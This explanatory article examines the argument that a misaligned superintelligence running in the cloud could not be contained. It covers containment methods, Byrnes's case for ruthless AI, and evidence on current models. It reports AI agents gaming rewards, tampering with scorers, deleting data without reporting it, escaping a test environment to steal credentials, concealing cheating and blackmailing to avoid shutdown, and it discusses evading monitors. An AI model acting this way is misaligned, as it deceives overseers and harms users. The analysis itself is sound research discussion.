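# The argument that a misaligned superintelligence running in the cloud could not be contained

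## What does the argument claim?

The argument concerns an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is far more capable than any person and has goals that conflict with human ones. If a company built such a system and sold access to it over the internet, the argument goes, nobody could reliably isolate it, watch it closely enough or switch it off, and it could go on to kill everyone. Supporters often compare this to handing control to a highly capable sociopath. No single text sets out the whole argument in this form. Its six premises draw on writers from the mathematician Alan Turing in 1951 to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in 2025.

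### How a model runs in the cloud

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), developers start with billions of random numbers and feed the model an example. A program then slightly adjusts each number according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times until the outputs become useful. Engineers don't write the resulting behavior by hand, and they can tell very little from the finished numbers about how the model will act.

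The file containing a model's weights does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. In cloud deployment, the provider keeps the file in data centers and sells access to the model. A customer sends a request over the internet, and a server in one of those data centers computes a reply from the weights and sends it back. The customer never receives the file. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. A provider can run many instances at once from identical weights, and starting another takes more chips but no more training. Because the weights are identical, a flaw in them is present in every instance.

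Three parties usually share control of a model running in the cloud. The developer trains the model, sets the rules for its use and can withdraw it from sale. A cloud company owns the buildings, chips and network, and can cut the power or take its machines back. One firm may be both developer and cloud company, but most developers rent at least some of their computing. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft's Azure cloud. The customer builds the model into a product or gives it a task, and chooses which files, accounts and passwords it gets. A bank, for example, can revoke the passwords it issued but cannot stop the copies working for other customers. The cloud company could stop all the machines, but it may not know what the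 bank's copy is doing on them.

Many customers now use models as agents, which act through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's accounts with little step-by-step direction. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, described one such agent, OpenClaw, designed to take the initiative on its user's behalf. The security firm Snyk had collected testimonials from people who ran entire companies through it, and from engineers whose agents fixed failing tests and proposed code changes while the engineers were away. Agents matter more to the argument than chatbots because an agent with a bank login can move money without persuading a person to do it.

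Engineers also design cloud services to be hard to interrupt. They treat a single point of failure (one part whose loss would stop the whole service) as a serious defect. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the discussion site EA Forum, points out that they even plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of the machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies this to AI, noting that companies can turn off individual servers, but a really strong system runs across many of them, so there is no single plug to pull. This falls well short of showing that nobody could stop such a system, because the provider can still shut down all the servers, as long as it knows where every copy is and the order goes through.

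### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that clearly outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also requires that the system be able to act in the physical world. *The Problem*, a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), requires that it substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. If the definition includes military superiority, anyone who grants that a superintelligence exists has already granted much of the case that it could defeat humanity, and the main dispute is then whether such a system can be built at all.

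A misaligned system has goals or dispositions that conflict with what its developers and the public want. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The standard example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which keeps pursuing a win and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, without hating the opponent. A system can become misaligned in two ways. Its developers may choose a goal that leaves out something people care about (a failure of outer alignment), or they may choose a decent goal but find that training has instilled a different one (a failure of inner alignment). MIRI regards the second problem as more basic, since choosing a good goal doesn't help developers who cannot instill it.

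The argument does not require the AI to be malicious. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy for the land even though most people bear them no ill will.

Containment means keeping a system's effects within limits that people set, by isolating it, monitoring it or shutting it down. Monitoring means checking its actions, outputs or internal activity for signs of harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system, or could do so only by accepting extreme losses. Loss of control would not necessarily be fatal, so the argument needs a further step to conclude that everyone would die.

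Extinction is the death of every human being. The term "existential catastrophe" is broader and also covers the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, for instance under a regime that nobody can ever remove. Authors use these terms loosely. Nielsen, for example, uses "xrisk" both for events that would kill everybody and for events that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, because the analysis overlaps. The difference matters a great deal to the argument about a cloud superintelligence, because its last step is that everyone dies, and a disaster that left survivors would refute that step.

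### The six premises

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence is misaligned.
3. Its developer deploys it widely through the cloud.
4. People cannot reliably isolate or monitor it.
5. People cannot shut it down in time.
6. Uncontained, it causes human extinction.

MIRI defends the first premise by arguing that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. When people have automated a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people can. Programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give a model ten times the computing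 power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AI research is also a mental task, so better AI systems could help build their successors faster.

This is a good argument against a natural ceiling, but a weaker one for speed. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. Science and politics offer very little practice of that kind. MIRI partly concedes this, saying that a civilization that thought ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time no matter who runs them.

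Premise 2 usually rests on the training process described above, which shapes a model's behavior but leaves its developers guessing at the reasons for it. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar, a fair guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Premise 3 rests on commercial incentives. Models that can read a customer's mail and browse the web earn more than models that cannot, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to keep extending that access for as long as it is profitable. They say this has already led to more AI activity than people can effectively monitor, which is one reason given for premise 4. Premise 5 rests on the worries that a clever system would hide its intentions until it was too late, and that economies would come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would be painful even for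 people who saw the danger. Premise 6 starts from the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If the first is false, there is no superintelligence. If the second is false, the superintelligence has aims that people share, and its reach through the cloud is mostly a benefit. If the fourth is false, operators detect the problem or contain it. The fifth is needed separately because a system that evades its monitors may still do visible damage while there is time to stop it. The sixth is needed because the world could lose control of an AI system and continue to exist.

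MIRI's broader argument does not need premise 3. MIRI holds that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone whether a private company or an army built it, and whether or not anyone sold access. A law that confined such systems to guarded laboratories would therefore answer the cloud argument but not MIRI's. The extra premise does make premises 4 and 5 easier to defend, because they only have to hold for a system that already has customers, tools and thousands of running copies.

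The first three premises describe a situation and the last three describe its consequences. A person can therefore accept the conditional claim (if a misaligned superintelligence ran widely in the cloud, people could not contain it and would die out) while doubting that the situation will ever arise. They might think that superintelligence is a century away, that better training will fix misalignment, or that governments will forbid wide release, and still agree that the first three premises together would be fatal. Nielsen writes that skeptics may be right that superintelligence is many decades off, or that today's language models will never get there, but that neither doubt affects the concern about what happens if someone eventually succeeds. A person could also expect premises 1 to 3 to hold within a few years and still think that shutting the system down will work.

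A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two claims can lie. Write *p*₁ for the probability of premise 1, *p*₂ for the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability of the whole chain is the product

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆,

while the conditional claim needs only *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆. With every factor at 0.9, the chain comes to about 53 percent and the conditional claim to about 73 percent. With every factor at 0.8, the figures are 26 and 51. These numbers are illustrations and nobody's estimate. They can also mislead in the skeptic's favor, because the premises lean on one another. MIRI's authors think a system capable enough to satisfy premise 1 would make premises 4 to 6 close to certain, and for someone with that view it would be a mistake to mark down each later step as if it were a fresh gamble.

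A December 2025 review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had not settled three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first question concerns premise 2, and the second concerns premises 4 to 6. The third bears on all the premises, since years of weaker systems misbehaving in public might lead people to build, deploy and guard the strong ones differently.

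Rejecting the argument does not imply that AI is safe. Nielsen thinks the debate about systems escaping control has distracted people from the simpler danger that superintelligence would make it cheap to discover and build weapons able to end civilization, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026. MIRI had predicted that AI systems short of superintelligence would have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and the leading models of late 2026 did. They outperformed specialists in parts of mathematics and programming but fell below ordinary professional standards in other work. Some of the people closest to the technology worried that superintelligence was not far off. Axios reported in September 2026 that several researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had warned within a single week that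 AI acting outside human control could destroy humanity. By then, AI companies were experimenting with layered defenses to detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and cut off their computing resources, but researchers did not know whether those defenses would work on a system designed to evade them.

### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

Turing raised the prospect of machines taking control twice in 1951, both times on BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a Manchester discussion program called The '51 Society, he argued that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The BBC broadcast the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May as one of five by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004)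 notes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the series repeatedly reassured listeners that computers were not on the way to becoming "electronic brains", and that Turing was the exception. He imagined people keeping the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species. In that broadcast he did not ask whether a machine cleverer than its operators would let them turn it off, and he expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.

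The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better one. The resulting "explosion" would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

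That proviso brings containment into the argument. Good relied on the machine itself to provide the method of controlling it, so people would have to trust its docility before they had any independent means of checking it. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a web collection, leaves the proviso out, while *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes it in full. Good wanted the machine built, and he opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depended on building it early.

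In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his own idea. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or with built-in rules, and using only results that people had examined. Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment in which a person is locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge thought that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He considered speed the lesser advantage, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never reach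 one human insight, and a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above the dog.

Vinge's objection to rules was economic. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favor the dangerous ones. This is an early form of premise 3, written before commercial cloud computing existed. The house story is less conclusive than Vinge made it sound, because it assumes that the masters act on the prisoner's advice, and even slow masters can decline to. Vinge would presumably reply that they built the prisoner to take its advice. He was more guarded about the outcome than his successors, and called physical extinction one of several possibilities.

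Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, divided the available defenses into two families in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes them as capability control, which limits what an advanced AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at. The EA Forum's entry on capability control lists the book's four kinds. Boxing isolates the system, incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals, stunting limits its abilities or information, and tripwires test it for signs of danger and halt it if they find one.

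Bostrom also argued that people would need a working method of control before the system became superintelligent, because afterward it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could constrain it. Premise 5 therefore has to be about whether people could switch the system off in time. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, argued that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that someone less careful will sooner or later run one without them. It also noted that this might be too pessimistic.

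Yudkowsky and Soares, who published their book in September 2025, now argue first that developers will not even try to contain an advanced AI, because they are connecting their models to the internet and to customers' mail as fast as they can. In the book's online supplement, they recall that fifteen years earlier skeptics used to say nobody would be foolish enough to let such an AI out of its box. The reply then, which Yudkowsky and Soares still believe, was that engineers could make an AI harmless by burying its computer in concrete, but it would then cure no diseases and invent nothing, and any channel that could carry its inventions out could also carry harm.

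The argument is plainly right about current products. Its claim that companies would treat a system they knew to be superintelligent in the same way is a prediction based on the companies' record. *Can we just pull the plug?* says that developers who caught models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the test was contrived or the model too incompetent to succeed. It adds that a smarter system would have every incentive to conceal its plans until it had escaped.

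Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful than Vinge that superhuman machines can be prevented. Vinge thought that if such machines were possible at all, competition would make them unavoidable, even if every government was terrified of them. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares chose the "if" in their book's title deliberately. The last part of the book covers how governments could stop premise 1 from coming true, and it cites the Cold War and ozone depletion as dangers that people have handled before.

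## Would a misaligned superintelligence be like a capable sociopath?

The comparison with a highly capable sociopath combines four claims: the system is indifferent to what happens to people, deceives them whenever doing so benefits it, is extremely capable, and holds a position of control. Only the indifference and deceit describe its character, so only they bear on premise 2, that the superintelligence is misaligned. The argument doesn't require the system to be malicious. Premise 1 already covers its ability, and its position results from how a company deploys it and from people's failure to contain it.

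Premise 2 could also be true of a system that is nothing like a sociopath. A machine that cared a great deal about people but had a slightly wrong idea of what is good for them would also be misaligned. A sociopathic system would be one especially bad result of training, and anyone who makes the comparison needs to explain why training would produce it.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes (2026) offers such an explanation in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. By a ruthless sociopath he means a system that will happily lie, cheat and steal when that serves its ends, and doesn't care whether anyone, including its programmers, lives or dies. He expects this "by default", meaning unless somebody invents techniques that don't yet exist. He grants the optimist that this is a very specific and strange thing to expect.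 Nearly everything in the world, a clod of dirt for example, is not a ruthless sociopath, so he needs a positive reason to think a superintelligence would be one.

His reasoning starts from what such a system could do without help, such as founding a company and running it for years, or inventing a new branch of science. An AI that picked its actions at random would practically never manage either. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, only two things could explain how the system finds the few sequences of actions that work among the enormous number that don't.

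One is what he calls consequentialism, meaning a way of choosing actions, not the ethical theory. The system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfill them. Two long-established kinds of AI work this way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. In model-based planning, a program predicts the result of each course of action and takes the one with the best prediction. Byrnes works on the safety of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that would do both.

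The other explanation is imitation. Developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do, and the system then does what it predicts. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, spend the first and largest part of their training, called pretraining, predicting text that people wrote. Byrnes believes that nearly all of their ability comes from pretraining.

A program that searches for the highest score is ruthless because it rejects dishonest or cruel actions only if the dishonesty or cruelty lowers the score. Byrnes says that people who built such programs before language models became dominant will confirm that the programs were ruthless whenever they worked at all. He cites a 2020 post by the AI company DeepMind on "specification gaming", in which programs meet an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose.

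The obvious remedy is to put honesty into the score, and here Byrnes gives his best example. Developers want to teach a system that it's bad to lie. They can only penalize the lies they notice, though, so the lesson that training actually delivers is that it's bad to get caught lying. Suppose they notice a given lie with probability *q*, an unnoticed lie gains the system *g* points, and a noticed one costs it *c* points. Lying then raises the expected score whenever

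(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *c*.

If the penalty is ten times the gain, honesty is the better choice only when the developers notice more than one lie in eleven. That may be easy with a clumsy liar, but a more capable system can choose to lie only when *q* is close to zero, where no finite penalty changes the calculation much. Byrnes thinks kinder-sounding goals fail too. "It's good if the human is happy" turns into making the human's happiness as probable as possible, and forcibly drugging the human is one way to do that.

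A system that gets its abilities by imitation has no such tendency, since the people it imitates are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes finally argues that imitation cannot produce a superintelligence. Humans invented language, science and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy without examples to copy, using the same brains they had in Pleistocene Africa. In one of his replies to readers, he proposes sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have built up comparable new knowledge. He thinks today's models would fail. If language models never pass this test, he argues, someone will eventually reach superintelligence by another method that relies on search. If they do pass, it will be because someone has added search to them. He expects search to make the system ruthless in either case.

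The weakest step is the claim that there are only two explanations. When a reader asked Byrnes how he knew this, he answered that if another approach plausibly led to superintelligence, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about the field today, but it can't rule out mixtures of the two methods, which companies now build.

Human beings are the other difficulty, because they search for ways to get what they want, and have built a civilization by doing so, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts and that nobody knows how to write the equivalent into an AI. He thinks a solution probably exists and is looking for it. His "default" therefore describes what researchers knew in early 2026, and it could stop being true without any change in the nature of intelligence.

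### Could imitation keep its human restraint?

Byrnes concedes that today's language models are mostly not ruthless. He divides pessimists about AI into two camps and places himself in the smaller, more pessimistic one. In his rather caricatured account, the larger camp puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 50 percent and expects a ruthless superintelligence only if careless programmers, bad actors or a competitive race produce one.

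Several commenters on the essay thought he had conceded more than he realized. They asked why a model that starts out with human-like restraint couldn't keep it while further training made the model more capable. One commenter thought it more than 50 percent likely that developers could give a language model a decent character and maintain it, producing AIs that do excellent science or run companies and still avoid anything very dangerous. Developers would continue the character training throughout, and the model would check what it learned against the values it already had. People seem to do something similar. As they get better at pursuing hard subgoals, they usually notice when success at a subgoal has undermined something they care about.

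Byrnes replied that this might work for a while but would fail under open-ended learning, the kind that creates whole new fields. He doesn't think a model could learn this way just by keeping notes. If a succession of clever people who knew no linear algebra tried to invent it, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next, nobody would have time to absorb the ideas well enough to add to them, however good the notes were. A model that invents new fields would therefore have to keep changing its own weights. It would also need a test for which new ideas to keep, or its mistakes would pile up. That test would in effect become its objective. After enough rounds, Byrnes argues, the niceness that came from human text would be diluted to nothing.

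The exchange is hard to judge because both sides were arguing about a system that nobody had built. Byrnes's reply is strongest if the AI learns alone for the equivalent of centuries, and weaker if a company retrains it every few months and people check the result each time. A cloud provider could in principle insist on that kind of retraining and checking.

Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so the claim that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation may not stay true for long. Byrnes said the share of computing power mattered less than whether the later training had made pretraining's influence irrelevant. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random weights and using no human text, and it turned out not to be psychopathic.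 He would "probably" feel confused if reinforcement learning went so far that a model no longer reasoned in any recognizable language but was still not psychopathic. He added that feeling confused is a weaker reaction than changing his mind.

### What restrains human psychopaths?

Psychologists study the human version as psychopathy. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people who lacked remorse and shame and had shallow feelings, yet seemed normal, charming and intelligent. He insisted that many of them were not criminals. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths. The figure fell to 1.2 percent when they counted only studies that used the standard instrument, a 20-item checklist that an assessor fills in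 from an interview and case records. Individual studies vary far more, and *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites estimates of 6, 12 and even 21 percent for particular groups. One of Byrnes's commenters put sociopaths at about 10 percent of the population, well above both pooled figures.

Whether such people do well in positions of power is less clear than popular books suggest. Sanz-García and colleagues found higher rates in samples from organizations than among students or the general public. They also describe an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, in which chief executives, lawyers, priests, chefs and civil servants were among the ten occupations with the most psychopathic traits. A separate survey of 3,388 people found more of these traits in managers than in non-managers. These findings don't establish that the traits helped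 people get their jobs or do them well, so they give only modest support to the idea that a lack of conscience is an advantage at the top.

A few percent of adults may lack a conscience, yet society still functions, partly because each of them has only one body, which has to sleep and which the police can lock up. A superintelligence running in the cloud would not have this limit, since it could run as many instances at once.

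A human sociopath also grows old. Dictatorships have often ended, or at least softened, when the dictator died. Software doesn't age, so a misaligned system could behave well for years before doing anything that gave it away. But some of this restraint might remain, because companies replace their models often. A system that expected to be replaced within months would have a reason to hurry, and hurried plans are easier to catch.

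Even the most powerful people are restrained by their need for allies. A tyrant needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and any of them may refuse an order or change sides. One of Byrnes's commenters remarked that no human has ever been free of the worry of losing power, or of dying painfully along with the people they love. A new superintelligence would still depend on people for a time to run the power stations and replace broken chips. This restraint would disappear if machines under its control could do that work. Its own copies might be allies that never defect, but only if they all wanted the same outcome in the world. If each copy wanted something for itself, they would be rivals. Byrnes said he had no opinion on which was more likely.

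Punishment is the hardest of these to carry over to an AI. Developers can retrain a misbehaving system or switch it off, and a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid both (a thesis called instrumental convergence). The threat of either could therefore deter it, but only from conduct people would detect. "It's bad to get caught lying" has the same problem.

Developers can also monitor and test an AI in ways that nobody can with a human psychopath. They can record everything it does, put copies of it through thousands of staged temptations, and examine at least some of its internal activity. A commenter thought this would make faking decency far harder for an AI than for a person. Byrnes was not reassured, because he expects a capable system to tell a staged situation from a real one. He also thinks that if developers found it scheming and trained it until the signs disappeared,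 they would mainly have taught it to hide its thoughts.

### Objections to the comparison

Byrnes's reasoning does not depend on the word "sociopath", which many people dislike because it applies a human personality disorder to software. They have a point. Cleckley's psychopaths included people who could not follow a life plan, whereas the AI in the argument is a superb planner. Human psychopaths also want familiar things such as money, sex and status, which makes them fairly predictable, while a misaligned AI might pursue something no person has ever wanted. But the reasoning concerns programs that search for high-scoring actions, and a program like Stockfish can do that without any disorder of feeling. People who infer from a friendly conversation that a model must be kind can also be accused of treating software as a person.

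One commenter objected more sharply that people worried about AI were frightened by a machine they had made up to be as alarming as possible. Byrnes acknowledges that his main concern is a kind of AI that does not exist, and that he has no direct evidence about how it would behave. Readers who give little weight to arguments without such evidence will not find his essay very persuasive.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the usual answer to people who hope that a mind able to outthink us would also see that it ought not to harm us. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, and greater skill doesn't determine the end. A better chemist can make better medicines or better poisons. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that anyone who truly grasped a moral truth would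 be moved by it. Human psychopathy is awkward for this view, since Cleckley's patients were often intelligent and could pass for normal, yet felt no remorse. These philosophers can reply that such people never really grasped the moral truths, although it is hard to see how anyone could check.

The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a brilliant and callous mind is possible. To show that companies are likely to build one, the argument needs something like Byrnes's account of training. Among humans, one of his commenters saw "only a vague and arguable tendency for smarter people to be nicer", and added that most of humanity would probably guess the opposite.

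A better version of the same hope is that decent behavior works better than exploitation. A commenter wrote that if he pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could get away with it, he would fail badly in the long run, because people read one another well and keeping up two stories is hard work. Humans seem to have evolved to be mostly sincere for that reason, and similar pressure might do the same for AI. Byrnes answered that keeping two stories straight is easy, as when people switch between discussing a television show's plot and its actors. He thinks lying exhausts most people emotionally because they aren't sociopaths. A ruthless agent can also notice and copy whatever works for a kind one.

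The copying argument is sound only if imitated concern works as well as real concern. If overseers can tell the two apart even some of the time, sincerity regains its advantage. The disagreement about character therefore depends partly on how well people can monitor an AI, which is the subject of premise 4.

The last objection, from one commenter, is that laws and norms might keep ruthless machines in check as they already do clever sociopaths. Another commenter replied that laws barely restrain human sociopaths, even though those sociopaths are not very good at getting around them. He added that AIs might maintain an orderly legal system among themselves in which people had the same standing that farm animals have now.

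The rarity of psychopaths strengthens the reply. By the pooled estimates, roughly 95 to 99 percent of adults are not psychopaths, and they are about as capable as those who are. They fill the police forces, courts and company boards. Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, so there would be no decent majority of equal ability to restrain them. If AIs differed in character, the objection would regain much of its force. One commenter imagined ruthless AIs that lie, cheat and do real damage but never gain control, because people and trustworthy AIs recognize them and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes warned that a smart ruthless system would behave cooperatively for as long as that served its goals. So it matters a good deal whether AI systems vary in character, and there is evidence on this for current systems.

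### How current models behave

In December 2026 the AI security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

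| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
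| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The individual figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small gaps between neighboring models are weak evidence of a real difference. But the highest figure is nearly eighty times the lowest, a gap far too large to be noise.

All these developers follow broadly the same recipe, pretraining on human text and then reinforcement learning. Cheating rates aren't high everywhere, as they ought to be if that recipe led to cheating by default in any strong sense. Which company did the training doesn't explain the difference either, since Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below its own Gemini 3.8 Flash. The details of training matter a great deal, and developers seem able to change them.

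An experiment at Anthropic suggests what one of those details is. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a large model on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. They meant the resulting model as a plausible stand-in for what a normal training run would produce if Anthropic had not worked hard to prevent cheating. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack in their simulations. Afterward, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials, and attacked what it had described as real outside systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward that.

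"By default" therefore has at least two meanings here. If it means what happens when developers take no special care, the Anthropic result supports Byrnes, since rewarding success by any means made a fairly well-behaved model ruthless. If it means what happens when developers use existing methods, Gray Swan's lowest scores are evidence against him, at least for systems of today's ability. Byrnes could fairly answer that he never claimed otherwise about today's language models. He predicts that existing methods will stop working as systems rely more on search, and scores from a single month can't test that. Qi and colleagues do expect reward hacking to get harder to remove as models become more capable.

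The Anthropic model also fell short of a full sociopath. It appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader and nothing to gain by cheating, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or pursuing reward beyond the task in hand. A sociopath in high office is dangerous largely because he has long-term plans. The experiment produced a model that was ruthless in pursuing reward on the task in hand but showed no sign of such plans, so it supports the claims of indifference and deceit better than the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would scheme patiently.

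Whether a model cheats depends on its circumstances as well as its training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Different tests also give very different results for similar models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and recorded a cheating rate of zero for one of Anthropic's. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early set of programming tasks. A single cheating rate is thus a poor summary of a model's character, and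 a model that behaves well alone may cheat when it works with others that do.

The evidence on deceit is less comforting than Gray Swan's best scores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' wishes, 25 of which involved both overstepping and some form of concealment. METR collected these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behavior is. In other experiments, models have blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

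Low scores also share the weakness in Byrnes's example about lying, because a test can count only the cheating it detects. UK AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads each run may miss some instances. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that their deliberately corrupted model was misaligned at all. After its models were involved in real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

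## What does running in the cloud add to the danger?

Premise 3 is that the developer deploys the misaligned superintelligence widely through the cloud. The system would then have many running instances, great speed, contact with a very large number of people and organizations, and permissions inside their accounts and machines. The contact and permissions come from selling access, but a developer with enough chips can run many fast instances before it has any customers.

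### How many instances could run at once?

A million misaligned instances could divide up a search for security holes, earn money in many markets at once, and carry on after operators had shut some of them down. The number that can run is

instances = computing capacity available for running models ÷ capacity that one instance needs.

Multiplying the number of instances by an instance's speed relative to a person gives the equivalent number of human workers. Instances can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, which multiplies the total by 4.2.

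Engineers measure this capacity in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could write at the end of 2025 if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. Those chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate falls as each instance has to keep more text in view, from 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens in view to 6 billion with 25,000 (typical of a coding agent) and 500 million with 128,000.

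A rack of 72 chips reads the weights from memory once for each step and applies them to every user it is serving, so adding users lengthens each step only a little until the chips run out of spare arithmetic capacity. In a simplified version of Epoch AI's model, they reach that limit at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000 tokens each, or 130 users with 25,000 tokens each.

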